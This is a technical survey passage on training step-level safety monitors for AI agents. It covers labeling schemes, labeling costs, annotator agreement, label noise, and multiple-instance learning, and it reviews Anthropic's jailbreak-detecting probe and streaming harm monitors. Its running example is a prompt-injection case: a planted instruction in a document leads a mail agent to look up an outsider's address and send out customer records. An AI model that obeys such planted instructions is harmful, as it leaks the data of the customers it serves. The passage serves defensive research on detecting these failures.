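In the methods so far, an unsafe label mostly means that the agent did something wrong at that step. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead labels prefixes by what comes next, to train a classifier that recognizes trouble before any single action breaks a rule. In one example, an agent sets up a graphics program that depends on an older GPU driver, then later plans to install a newer driver for an unrelated task. Updating a driver is normally harmless, but this update would break the graphics program.

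The JANUS procedure starts with simulated runs, in which language models write the task, invent the tools, play the agent and make up the tools' replies. A reviewing model rejects runs that don't show the intended risk. The team then splits each run at several important decisions, and GPT-5.5 labels the part before each split:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The task can go on without harm | 34,100 |
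| Potentially unsafe | There is real risk but no explicit harmful intent | 22,415 |
| Unsafe | The prefix gives enough evidence that harm will follow | 18,665 |

That makes 75,180 examples. GPT-5.5 also summarizes what happened after each split, and the classifier learns to predict that summary. The middle label covers cases like step 5 of the mail run, where a risk is visible but nothing has gone wrong yet. In the tests, only "unsafe" blocked an action, so the team let doubtful actions proceed.

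Each prefix in JANUS has one recorded continuation, though the same prefix could have continued differently. In each StepGen group, for example, the first three runs share a beginning, but one ends in harm and two end safely. A labeler who judged only by the outcome would label that shared text unsafe in one run and safe in the other two. The JANUS definitions reduce this problem by calling for evidence in the prefix, but the labeler still sees only one continuation.

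For a Monte Carlo estimate, the agent continues from the prefix several times instead of once, with some randomness, and the label is the share of continuations that end badly. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized this method for mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. StepWiser gets its labels in a similar way. The method is harder to use with agents because the developer needs an environment that can return to its exact state after each step, and some way to judge whether each continuation caused harm.

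If three of eight continuations from step 4 of the mail run end in a leak, the estimated risk is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17, so eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The estimate also depends on the agent, since one that always ignores planted instructions would have an estimated risk of zero from the same prefix.

*Math-Shepherd* also has a yes-or-no version, which counts a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Developers could adapt this to safety in two ways. They could label a prefix unsafe if any continuation causes harm. But if each continuation has a 10% chance of causing harm, at least one of eight will do so with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the label is nearly random. Alternatively, they could label a prefix safe if any continuation avoids harm. This label changes only once harm is unavoidable, so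 it identifies the last step at which harm could have been prevented but can miss an earlier policy breach.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of continuations with a binary search. They test the middle of a solution first, and if some continuation still reaches the right answer, they look for the first error in the second half. A seven-step solution then needs about three tests instead of seven. The search suits finding the last step at which harm can still be prevented, because once harm is irreversible, no later step can undo it. A general risk score can rise when the agent reads a planted instruction and fall again when the agent decides to ignore it, so the search doesn't suit that kind of label.

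### What 3,000 runs would cost

This example uses 3,000 runs of seven steps each, or 21,000 steps, which is close to the size of StepSafe's training set. Half the runs are unsafe, and the first unsafe step is the fifth on average. The prices and human working times are assumptions. An annotator earns $30 an hour, takes 20 seconds to read a step and 15 seconds to make and record a judgment, and reads the whole run under every labeling scheme. A language model costs $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written.

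| What the developer collects | Amount | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per episode | 3,000 labels | 129 hours | $3,900 |
| One label per step | 21,000 labels | 204 hours | $6,100 |
| Only the first unsafe step, or "none" | 3,000 answers | 135 hours | $4,100 |
| Eight continuations per step | 144,000 continuations | None | $2,400 |

An episode label takes 155 seconds per run (7 × 20 + 15), and labeling every step takes 245 seconds (7 × 20 + 7 × 15). Marking the first unsafe step takes 155 seconds for a safe run, and the unsafe half of the runs need one more judgment to identify the step.

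The seventh step needs no continuations because the run is over. The other six need eight each and have between one and six steps left to run, so the agent has to generate 8 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 168 new steps for each original seven-step run. If the agent reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each new step, generation costs about $1,600. Using a model that reads 5,000 tokens to judge each continuation adds about $800. In StepGuard's tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the classifier took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time, which leaves about eight seconds of other work per checked tool call. At that speed, the 504,000 new steps would take about 1,100 hours, though many could run in parallel.

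Having a model mark landmarks is far cheaper than any of these. If it reads each run once (5,000 tokens) and writes 500 tokens, labeling 3,000 runs costs $24. Adding a verifier that reads 2,000 tokens per step (about the median length of StepSafe's supervised examples) and writes 200 would cost another $67. StepGen's method costs more because it discards some groups of runs. At a survival rate of 31%, getting 3,000 usable runs in groups of four requires generating about 9,700. At the same token prices, that would still likely cost only hundreds of dollars. Training is also a minor expense, since training StepGuard took only about eight GPU-hours.

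Among the human schemes, marking the first unsafe step is the best value. An annotator who labels an episode honestly has already read the run and, if it is unsafe, found something wrong with it. Recording where the problem first occurs adds half a judgment per run on average, while labeling every step adds six. The extra cost is therefore one-twelfth that of full step labels, however long each judgment takes. With 49 steps per run, as in the *AgentDoG2* benchmark, the fraction would be about one-hundredth.

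That one answer also provides labels for most of the steps. All seven steps of a safe run are safe, and so is every step before the marked one in an unsafe run, so a mark at step 5 gives four safe labels and one unsafe label. The whole set yields 10,500 labels from the safe runs and 7,500 from the unsafe ones, or 18,000 of the 21,000 that full labeling would provide. The missing 3,000 belong to steps after the first violation. These matter least because the monitor should already have stopped the run, and they are often the hardest to judge.

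An auditor that has to list every violation does need the later labels. A single mark also omits the warning signs before the violation, which StepSafe records as the signal, although marking the signal step too would add only another half judgment per run. The 15-second estimate is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because deciding whether the address lookup or the email was the first unsafe act can take much longer than seeing that the run went wrong. A second reviewer, as in *DreamGuard*, would double the $4,100, not including the cost of settling disagreements.

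## How often are step labels wrong, and what does that do to the classifier?

How often the first reviewer is wrong determines whether a second is worth the money, and step labels can go wrong in four ways. Careful people disagree about which step was unsafe. A labeler who has read the ending may fault a step that looked fine at the time. Monte Carlo labels record what happened after a step, not whether the step was acceptable. And when a model writes the labels, the classifier learns that model's mistakes, which a test labeled by the same model won't reveal.

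### Two careful labelers, two answers

Suppose two people label the mail run. One marks step 5, the address lookup, because the assistant is carrying out the planted instruction. The other marks step 6, because sending the records causes harm and looking up an address doesn't. Published rules support both choices. *HazardAuditor* defines unsafe behavior as acting on a malicious instruction, while the StepSafe rules treat a lookup as information gathering. If the mail server held outgoing messages for an hour, a third labeler who waits for actual harm might choose an even later step.

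The first two labelers agree that the run is unsafe, and they agree on five of its six steps, or 83%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce, is lower. One labeler calls two of the six steps unsafe and the other calls one unsafe, so chance alone would give (4/6)(5/6) + (2/6)(1/6) = 61%, and

κ = (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.57

If we compare only which step the labelers marked as the first unsafe one, they agree 0% of the time, or 100% if we count answers one step apart as a match. Published agreement figures also vary with what each study counted.

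Two datasets give figures for agents. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled each of 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains generated runs in which an agent causes harm without being attacked, and three people accepted or rejected each run as a whole. *StepShield* and *DreamGuard* also report agreement on their step labels.

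| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Every step: correct, neutral or wrong | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| Felicia and colleagues | The step at which the agent goes rogue | – | 0.82 |
| *DreamGuard*, three benchmarks | The first hazard step, exactly | 79.6–88.1% | – |
| *DreamGuard*, three benchmarks | The first hazard step, within one step | 89.6–95.1% | – |
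| *DreamGuard*, three benchmarks | Whether the run has a hazard step | – | 0.84–0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to accept a whole run | 80.8% | 0.54 |

These numbers probably make the step labels look more accurate than they are. Fan and colleagues showed their annotators official solutions and the labels of three language models. They also counted every step that depended on an error as wrong until the agent corrected it, so two annotators who agreed on the first error would tend to agree on the steps after it. Both *DreamGuard* reviewers started from the same model's proposal. The StepShield annotators were four of the paper's authors. According to the main text, they reviewed every run, but according to the appendix, they reviewed only the runs that an automatic check had flagged and a 20% sample of the rest.

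Someone could reject a generated run because it was implausible, whatever its label, so the low figure for whole runs doesn't mean that episode labels are less reliable than step labels. Wang and colleagues kept only the 685 of 1,147 candidate runs that all three people accepted. Even on these runs, trained people who took the test without seeing the answers scored about 90 out of 100 at locating the risky steps, with credit for any answer within three steps.

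The *DreamGuard* figures come closest to the mail example. Two reviewers chose different first hazard steps in 12% to 20% of cases, and about half of those disagreements were by one step. For a monitor, the direction of a one-step error matters more than its size, because a label one step too early teaches the classifier to stop one harmless action, while a label one step too late can teach it to allow the records to be sent.

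### Labels written by someone who knows the ending

Labelers usually read the finished run. The *DreamGuard* reviewers, for instance, used the consequences of each action to find the first hazard. A monitor has to judge step 5 before seeing its consequences, when the assistant might still be about to report the address to the security team.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how much seeing the end of a run helps a model judge it. They tested models on complete unsafe runs and on unsafe runs cut off just after the first risky action. Their reported scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 350 of 400 complete runs but only 161 of 400 shortened ones. The drop also has causes other than the loss of hindsight. The risky runs contain more than two risky steps on average, so the complete versions gave the model more chances to notice something. The model was also more reluctant to flag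 shortened runs, and its false alarm rate fell from 24% to 7%. Still, a strong model missed most violations at the point where a monitor would need to catch them, which suggests that labels at those steps often depend on later evidence.

Training can't give a classifier evidence that is missing from the prefix. Suppose 100 prefixes look alike, and labelers mark 30 of them unsafe because those runs ended badly. The best possible classifier would give all 100 a probability of 0.3. That accurately predicts how often such runs end badly, but it is wrong as a judgment of the latest action, which was equally acceptable in all 100 runs. An operator who blocks everything above 0.25 would block all 100.

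### What a Monte Carlo label measures

A Monte Carlo label for a step depends on how the model's continuations from that step turn out. In mathematics, a wrong step gets a good label if the model later fixes the mistake, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model makes an error afterward. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove either problem.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels of this kind with the human step labels in PRM800K. They used seven different models to write the continuations, and the labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 66.5% agreement, higher than the 63.1% from a general model with 32 billion. *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise mainly to the limits of the model that completes the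 solutions, but using a stronger model may not fix it. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it may also reach the right answer more often after a wrong one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect on trained classifiers. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources:

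| Source of the step labels | Training examples | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when picking from eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because only their labels differ. Human labels gave the best results for locating errors despite covering less than a third as much data, though the solutions were also different. The ranking reverses for picking answers, where it helps to predict whether a solution will succeed.

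The bias is clearest on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems were mislabeled because the model couldn't finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels ranked solutions best by the last step's score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of all the step scores. The Monte Carlo classifiers had learned to predict the outcome, so their last prediction used the most information.

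Similar errors can occur in safety labels. If the mail server rejects the message at step 6 in every continuation, no harm follows and the step looks safe, although the assistant broke the policy by trying to send it. If an agent obeys planted instructions half the time, merely opening the document at step 4 looks dangerous.

### When a model labels both the training data and the test

Having a language model read and label the steps avoids the Monte Carlo bias but introduces another. In the data of Fan and colleagues, people settled the final labels by discussion, and the labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched them on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The team also found that models tend to label steps as correct and struggle to distinguish harmless exploration from errors. These labels judge task progress, and agreement on safety could be better or worse. But a classifier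 trained on such labels would learn the same bias, and a test labeled by the same model would count the resulting errors as correct.

StepSafe is exposed to this problem because GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the steps for both training and testing. The labeler starts from the dataset's episode label, which may bias it toward finding a violation in every run marked "unsafe". Gu and colleagues have the second model, the verifier, look for support for each proposed step label in the prefix, without seeing the episode label or the labeler's reasoning. Exact matching of quotations catches invented evidence, but not real quotations that the labeler misread. If the labeler can't find support for a run's "unsafe" label, the run still counts toward classification scores but not toward timing scores.

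The team also checked the harm steps, meaning the last preventable steps, against the released episode labels. For each of 14 classifiers, they computed recall as the share of unsafe runs flagged at any point, and again as the share flagged no later than the annotated harm step. If the labeler had put the harm steps too early, many timely flags would count as late, and the second figure would fall well below the first. The difference was at most 2.3 points for 12 of the 14 classifiers, and the classifiers ranked almost identically on both measures (rank correlation 0.991).

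This is good evidence that the harm steps aren't too early, but it can't show whether they are too late. If the labeler had put every harm step at the end of its run, the two figures would be equal and the correlation would be 1, yet the labels would be useless for measuring timing. The check also leaves out the signal and boundary steps. StepSafe's timing results depend on the model's judgment, but its J depends on that judgment less, because it uses the released labels to count catches and false alarms. To find errors that the training and test labels share, people would have to label a sample of the test steps without seeing the model's answers.

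### Why the errors pile up in the "unsafe" labels

Even accurate labelers produce many false "unsafe" labels when unsafe steps are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps are unsafe, and the labelers catch 95% of the unsafe steps but wrongly mark 2% of the safe ones as unsafe. They correctly mark 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 steps as unsafe and wrongly mark 0.02 × 970 = 19.4. So 19.4 of the 47.9 "unsafe" labels, or about 40%, are false, even though 97.9% of all the labels are right. Only 1.5 of the 952 "safe" labels are wrong.

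The share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong falls quickly as unsafe steps become more common. The same labelers would get 11% of these labels wrong if 15% of steps were unsafe, and 2% if half were. Developers who plant violations in generated runs therefore get a smaller share of wrong "unsafe" labels than those who label ordinary recorded work, where unsafe steps are rarer.

Balancing the classes so that each has equal total weight in training, as StepSafe does, raises the 19 false labels' share of the weight from 2% to about 20%. With ordinary supervised training, a classifier that can perfectly tell safe steps from unsafe ones would then give a safe step a 0.29 probability of being unsafe, compared with 0.02 without balancing.

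*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for how random errors affect learning. Let φ be the features of a step, q the probability that an ideal classifier would give it, and η the chance that its label is flipped. At the ideal weights, the mean squared size of the gradient, which is the adjustment that one label causes, is

‖φ‖² × [(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η]

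For a clearly safe step with q = 0.01, the bracket is 0.0099 if the labels have no errors and 0.029 if 2% are flipped. A 2% error rate roughly triples the mean squared adjustment from an easy step, which makes a typical adjustment about 1.7 times as large, and most of the increase is noise. Since most steps in agent runs are easy, this noise can outweigh the useful signal from the few hard ones.

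With enough data, the classifier still reaches the right verdicts despite random errors at these rates, because 0.29 is below one half. Systematic errors, however, don't average out. Suppose all 19 of the labelers' false marks fall on 30 steps in which an agent sends records to someone entitled to them. Most of those steps are then labeled unsafe, so the classifier learns to block legitimate transfers, and more data labeled the same way would increase its confidence in that mistake.

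Copying an episode label onto every step produces more errors, and they are all systematic. Suppose the 1,000 steps come from 40 runs of 25 steps, and the 30 unsafe steps are in 13 of those runs:

| How the steps get their labels | Unsafe steps marked "unsafe" | Safe steps marked "unsafe" | False share of "unsafe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge each step | 28.5 of 30 | 19.4 of 970 | 40% |
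| Copied from the episode label | 30 of 30 | 295 of 970 | 91% |

These proportions are close to those in Wang and colleagues' data, which has 978 risky steps in 430 risky runs of roughly 24 steps each. Copying the episode label to every step never misses an unsafe step, provided the episode labels are right, but it also labels every step before the violation as unsafe.

For task errors, where one mistake tends to spoil the steps after it, copying the episode's label onto every step mislabels a smaller share of them. In Fan and colleagues' failed runs, 32% to 65% of steps were wrong, depending on the type of task, so labeling every step "wrong" would mislabel the other 35% to 68%. Labeling every step of the successful runs "correct" would miss the 4% to 14% that were wrong.

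### Remedies and the evidence for them

Checking the "unsafe" labels a second time takes little work because there are so few of them. In the example, a second person with the same error rates would review 48 steps instead of 1,000. If both people have to agree, 27.1 true labels and 0.4 false ones remain. The false share drops from 40% to about 1%, but the share of unsafe steps missed rises from 5% to 10%. These figures assume that the two people make mistakes independently. If both misunderstand who may receive customer records, they will confirm each other's errors.

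Zhang and colleagues applied agreement filtering to automatic labels. They kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A classifier trained on the filtered set located errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduced the amount of training data needed but didn't clearly improve on the judge alone. It also tends to discard difficult cases, because the two methods are most likely to disagree on them, and a safety classifier needs to be trained on those cases.

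Another option is to correct the labels. Xie and colleagues had a language model look for continuations that reached the right answer only by fixing the step being labeled, and counted those as failures. With one of the seven models, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to as much as 71%. They then trained a classifier in rounds and used its score in place of any label that differed from it by more than a set amount. On the same 128,000 solutions, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second.

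The second correction would be risky for safety. It works only if a confident classifier is more likely to be right than a label it contradicts, and early in training a classifier may confidently classify a rare violation as safe because it has seen few like it. The correction would then overwrite the few labels that could have fixed this error. A developer could limit the damage by sending disputed "unsafe" labels to a person instead.

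Soft labels replace 0 and 1 with values in between, and whether they help seems to depend on what those values measure. Zhang and colleagues used the share of successful continuations as the target. On unfiltered data, soft and hard labels gave the same average F1 of 40.2, and after filtering, hard labels were clearly better. Their explanation is that a correct step on a hard problem gets a target well below 1, and that eight continuations give only a crude estimate. If half the labelers called the address lookup unsafe, a target of 0.5 would instead record real doubt about the rule, but this experiment didn't test labels of that kind. The support for DreamGuard's gradually rising targets is only indirect. Removing the predictor that learns from them raised false alarms on one benchmark from 9.8% to 24.9%, but that removed the whole predictor, not just its soft labels.

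Leaving unclear steps out of training avoids having to choose a cutoff for how many successful continuations make a step correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reports that steps labeled correct based on very few successful continuations behave like flipped labels and harm training. However, Zhang and colleagues got worse results whenever they required more than one success in eight to label a step correct. Both findings could hold if these steps include both wrong steps that the model later repaired and correct steps in hard problems. Labeling them all wrong would then harm training more than labeling them all correct, and dropping them would avoid both errors. Gu and colleagues dropped steps they couldn't defensibly label, but didn't measure how much this helped.

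Matched pairs of safe and unsafe runs address hindsight more directly. In the 512 pairs that Gu and colleagues constructed, every step before the boundary has the target "continue" in both runs, so the ending can't influence those labels. Training without the constructed runs made every reported measure worse, but that experiment removed both runs in each pair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. StepGuard's six-point gain from harmless uses of the same tools is better evidence because the amount of training data stayed the same.

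Matched pairs of safe and unsafe runs also expose a classifier that has learned the topic instead of the violation. Gu and colleagues matched 327 unsafe runs from existing benchmarks with safe runs of the same task. Before any safety training, their base model flagged both runs in 55% of the pairs. But matched runs can be unrepresentative too. In Felicia and colleagues' StepShield tests, the same language-model judge raised false alarms on 36.4% of the clean runs in the large paired set, but on only 5.6% of those built from new incident templates. A developer who set the alarm threshold on the first set would have expected a false-alarm rate more than six times that of the second.

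## Can a classifier learn to score steps from whole-episode labels alone?

Copying an unsafe run's label onto every step marks many harmless steps as unsafe, but there are better ways to use an episode label. Gan and colleagues located the first errors in math solutions much better by passing the final answer's label back through the steps than by copying it onto every step.

Every step of a safe run is safe, so only the steps of unsafe runs have unknown labels. The classifier has to learn which of those steps broke the policy.

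### Learning from a bag of steps

Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. The training data come in bags, and each bag has one label, which is positive if at least one item in the bag is positive. Here the bags are episodes and the items are steps:

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_T)

where yₜ is 1 if step t is unsafe and Y is 1 if the episode is. The classifier scores every step, and the training program combines the scores, or the losses computed from them, and compares them with Y. The classifier has to learn which steps are at fault by comparing runs. Opening an invoice happens in safe runs and unsafe ones, so the safe runs push its score down. Sending customer records to an outsider happens only in unsafe runs, so nothing pushes that score down.

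The way the program combines steps determines which of them the training signal reaches. Suppose a half-trained classifier gives the last three actions of the mail run logits of −2, 0 and 2. A logit is a score that the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability, in this case 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. If the episode is unsafe, each step's loss pushes its logit up with a force of 1 − p. If the episode is safe, the loss pushes it down with a force of p. The program then multiplies each push by a weight. Under the mean rule, every step has a weight of one third. Under the maximum rule, the highest-scoring step has all the weight. Under the softmax rule, each step's weight is proportional to eᶻ. If we treat the weights as fixed, the pushes are:

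| Episode label and rule | Opens the document (0.12) | Looks up the address (0.50) | Sends the records (0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, mean | up 0.29 | up 0.17 | up 0.04 |
| Unsafe, maximum | 0 | 0 | up 0.12 |
| Unsafe, softmax | up 0.01 | up 0.06 | up 0.10 |
| Safe, mean | down 0.04 | down 0.17 | down 0.29 |
| Safe, maximum | 0 | 0 | down 0.88 |
| Safe, softmax | down 0.00 | down 0.06 | down 0.76 |

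The mean rule is the same as copying the episode's label onto every step. In an unsafe episode, it applies the largest correction to the step that looks most harmless, because that step's score is furthest from the label.

The maximum rule avoids this problem but depends entirely on the highest-scoring step. Early in training the scores are close to random, so the highest-scoring step may be an ordinary invoice. Training then raises the invoice's score further, and only safe runs with similar steps can bring it back down. The softmax rule is a compromise that still gives the address lookup about half as much signal as the email.

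None of these rules can separate steps that always occur together. If every unsafe run in the training set contains both the lookup and the email, and no safe run contains either, the classifier can fit every label by flagging the lookup alone. The refusal runs that StepGen generates would prevent this, because they contain the lookup without the email and are labeled safe. A developer can therefore teach a classifier to locate violations from episode labels alone, if the training set includes safe runs that contain the harmless steps without the violation.

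### Anthropic's token-by-token probe

Anthropic uses episode labels this way to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful information from a model. Its Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, were trained on synthetic conversations generated from written rules. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. It covers requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

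The first stage of the new system is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activations as input as the model generates each token. At token t, the probe computes the logit zₜ = W·ψₜ + b, where ψₜ is the activations and W and b are learned. This adds almost no computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

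The probe must score every token so that it can stop a response partway through, but its training data have only one label per exchange (the prompt and the whole response). Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training to handle this mismatch.

First, they average the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits over a 16-token window prevents a single outlier token from causing a response to be flagged. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.99. In deployment, the team replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

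Second, they weight each token's loss by the softmax rule:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss that process reward models use for each step, and y is the exchange's label. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The formula approaches the maximum rule as τ nears zero and the mean rule as τ grows. The team used τ = 1.

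The weighting matters most when a safe and an unsafe exchange start the same way. With equal weights, the two labels push the shared beginning in opposite directions, and its predicted probability of harm settles at 0.5 although nothing harmful has happened yet. Suppose the shared part consists of three positions with logits of 0, followed by one position with a logit of 3 in the unsafe exchange and 0 in the safe one. In the unsafe exchange, the last position gets most of the weight, so each shared position gets an upward push of only 0.02. In the safe exchange, all four positions have equal weight, and each shared position gets a downward push of 0.125. This is almost six times as strong as the upward push, so the probe learns that the beginning is harmless.

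Cunningham and colleagues tested the parts of this design on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts never appeared in the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The probe with neither change blocked the fewest attacks. Each change alone lowered the attack success rate, and both together lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did a loss that used the highest score so far as the prediction. That loss sends a training signal to only one position at a time, which the team says can make the probe hard to train.

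In the deployed system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system recorded its decisions without acting on them and flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that the first Constitutional Classifiers had refused. People trying to break the new system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Exchange labels are therefore good enough to train a classifier that has to interrupt responses in real use.

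The experiments don't include a probe trained on token labels, which might have done better. They also don't measure where in the response the probe flags an attack, because a flag anywhere counts as a block. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This would be expected if it had partly learned to detect the topic, since a label for the whole exchange doesn't separate a harmful sentence from the chemistry around it.

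The sliding window also suits tokens better than tool calls, because harmful text usually continues for many tokens, while an agent can do irreversible damage in one action. If four steps have logits of −2, −2, 0 and 4, the last step alone gets a 98% probability of harm, but averaging the logits over all four lowers it to 50%.

### Do token labels do better?

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Judgment to Interference* that a classifier for unfinished text should learn from labels on individual tokens. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses whose tokens were labeled automatically. A language model judged each sentence, and a program then labeled the content words in harmful sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. This rule marks about a third of the words in the harmful responses.

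Their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, has one part that scores tokens and another that scores the finished response. A third term in the loss keeps the two consistent:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

where c_hol is the score for the whole response and c_tok is the highest token score. If the response score is high, this term pushes the highest token score up. It is a form of the maximum rule, so the method combines token labels with multiple-instance learning. Removing the term lowered macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) from 97.9 to 92.5 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and by about one point in the two other sizes.

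The full monitor stopped a response after flagging four tokens. It reached macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9, depending on its size, while classifiers of the same sizes that read the whole response scored between 92.8 and 98.2. On average, the monitor caught harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. The whole-response classifiers scored only 78.6 to 88.8 when applied to unfinished text. The largest caught 98% of harmful responses but passed just 63% of harmless ones.

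This comparison shows that a classifier needs training on prefixes to judge prefixes. It doesn't show that the training needs token labels, because the whole-response classifiers used none of the pooling rules above. When the team removed the token labels from its own method, false alarms became frequent. But this was a weak test of episode labels, because the only remaining term that acts directly on token scores is L_logic, which can only push them up. Suppose a harmless response has a response score of 0.05 and one token wrongly scored at 0.8. The term is then −log 0.99, which is already close to zero, and raising the token's score would reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues' loss would instead push that token's score down strongly.

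A later system reaches competitive scores without token labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, started from Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads finished text, and looked for warning signs in its internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations at each token as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they took its highest value anywhere in a text and compared safe texts with unsafe ones:

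s = (mean over unsafe texts − mean over safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

They kept the features with the highest s, typically 32. At each new token, the risk score is the sum of these features' values, each multiplied by its s. They call the method training-free, although it uses one label per text to choose and weight the features.

| F1 on responses | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Average |
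|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, with token labels | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion parameters | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |

NExT-Guard's lead on responses comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF. Without it, NExT-Guard averages 82.1 and the token-trained version of Qwen3Guard averages 83.7. Fang and colleagues chose their features using the training portions of existing safety datasets and ran the other systems as released, so part of the SafeRLHF gain may come from learning that kind of dataset's boundary between safe and unsafe. On the other two datasets, the systems with and without token labels perform about equally, which is still a good result for NExT-Guard because it doesn't need those labels.

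Fang and colleagues also checked timing on 300 responses, which they selected because the harmful part was easy to find. People marked the first harmful token in each. NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed across positions in roughly the same way as these marks, while the two token-trained systems tended to raise alarms earlier, before anything harmful had appeared. This casts doubt on the 18% figure for the Streaming Content Monitor, since some of its speed may come from reacting to suspicious words. FineHarm's labeling rule could encourage that, because it marks every content word in a harmful sentence, including innocent ones. The similar distributions don't prove that NExT-Guard found the right token in each response, and the test covered only easy cases.

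### Watching an agent's risk build up

Agent runs have fewer steps than a response has tokens, and each step matters more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, trained a classifier for agent runs using only episode labels. A language model that isn't fine-tuned for the task reads the run, and the classifier takes the model's internal activations at each agent action. The classifier's first network summarizes each action's activations as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. Its second network reads these summaries in order and, after each action, outputs a probability that the whole run is unsafe.

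The second network's training objective has three parts. The final-state loss compares the last prediction with the episode label. The prefix loss pushes every prediction in a safe run toward zero, but in an unsafe run it pushes predictions toward one only gradually. After step t of T, its weight is

wₜ = [(t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ)]^γ, or zero if t/T is below ρ

where ρ sets when the pressure begins and γ how sharply it rises. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the six steps of the mail run would get weights of 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The ranking loss penalizes an unsafe run if a later step doesn't score higher than an earlier one by some margin. The three parts have weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 in the total.

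The weights fit the mail run because its violation comes last. In a 20-step run with a violation at step 2, the same settings would not push steps 2 to 10 toward "unsafe", although the harm had already happened. The schedule depends only on a step's position because, without step labels, the developer knows nothing else about the step.

To test how well classifiers detect unsafe runs before they finish, Li and colleagues cut each run after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps. At each cut, they computed the probability that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one, then averaged the four results. Random scores would average 50%. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic agent runs, TRACES averaged 82.2%, and the best competing method, a version of AgentDoG, averaged 62.9%.

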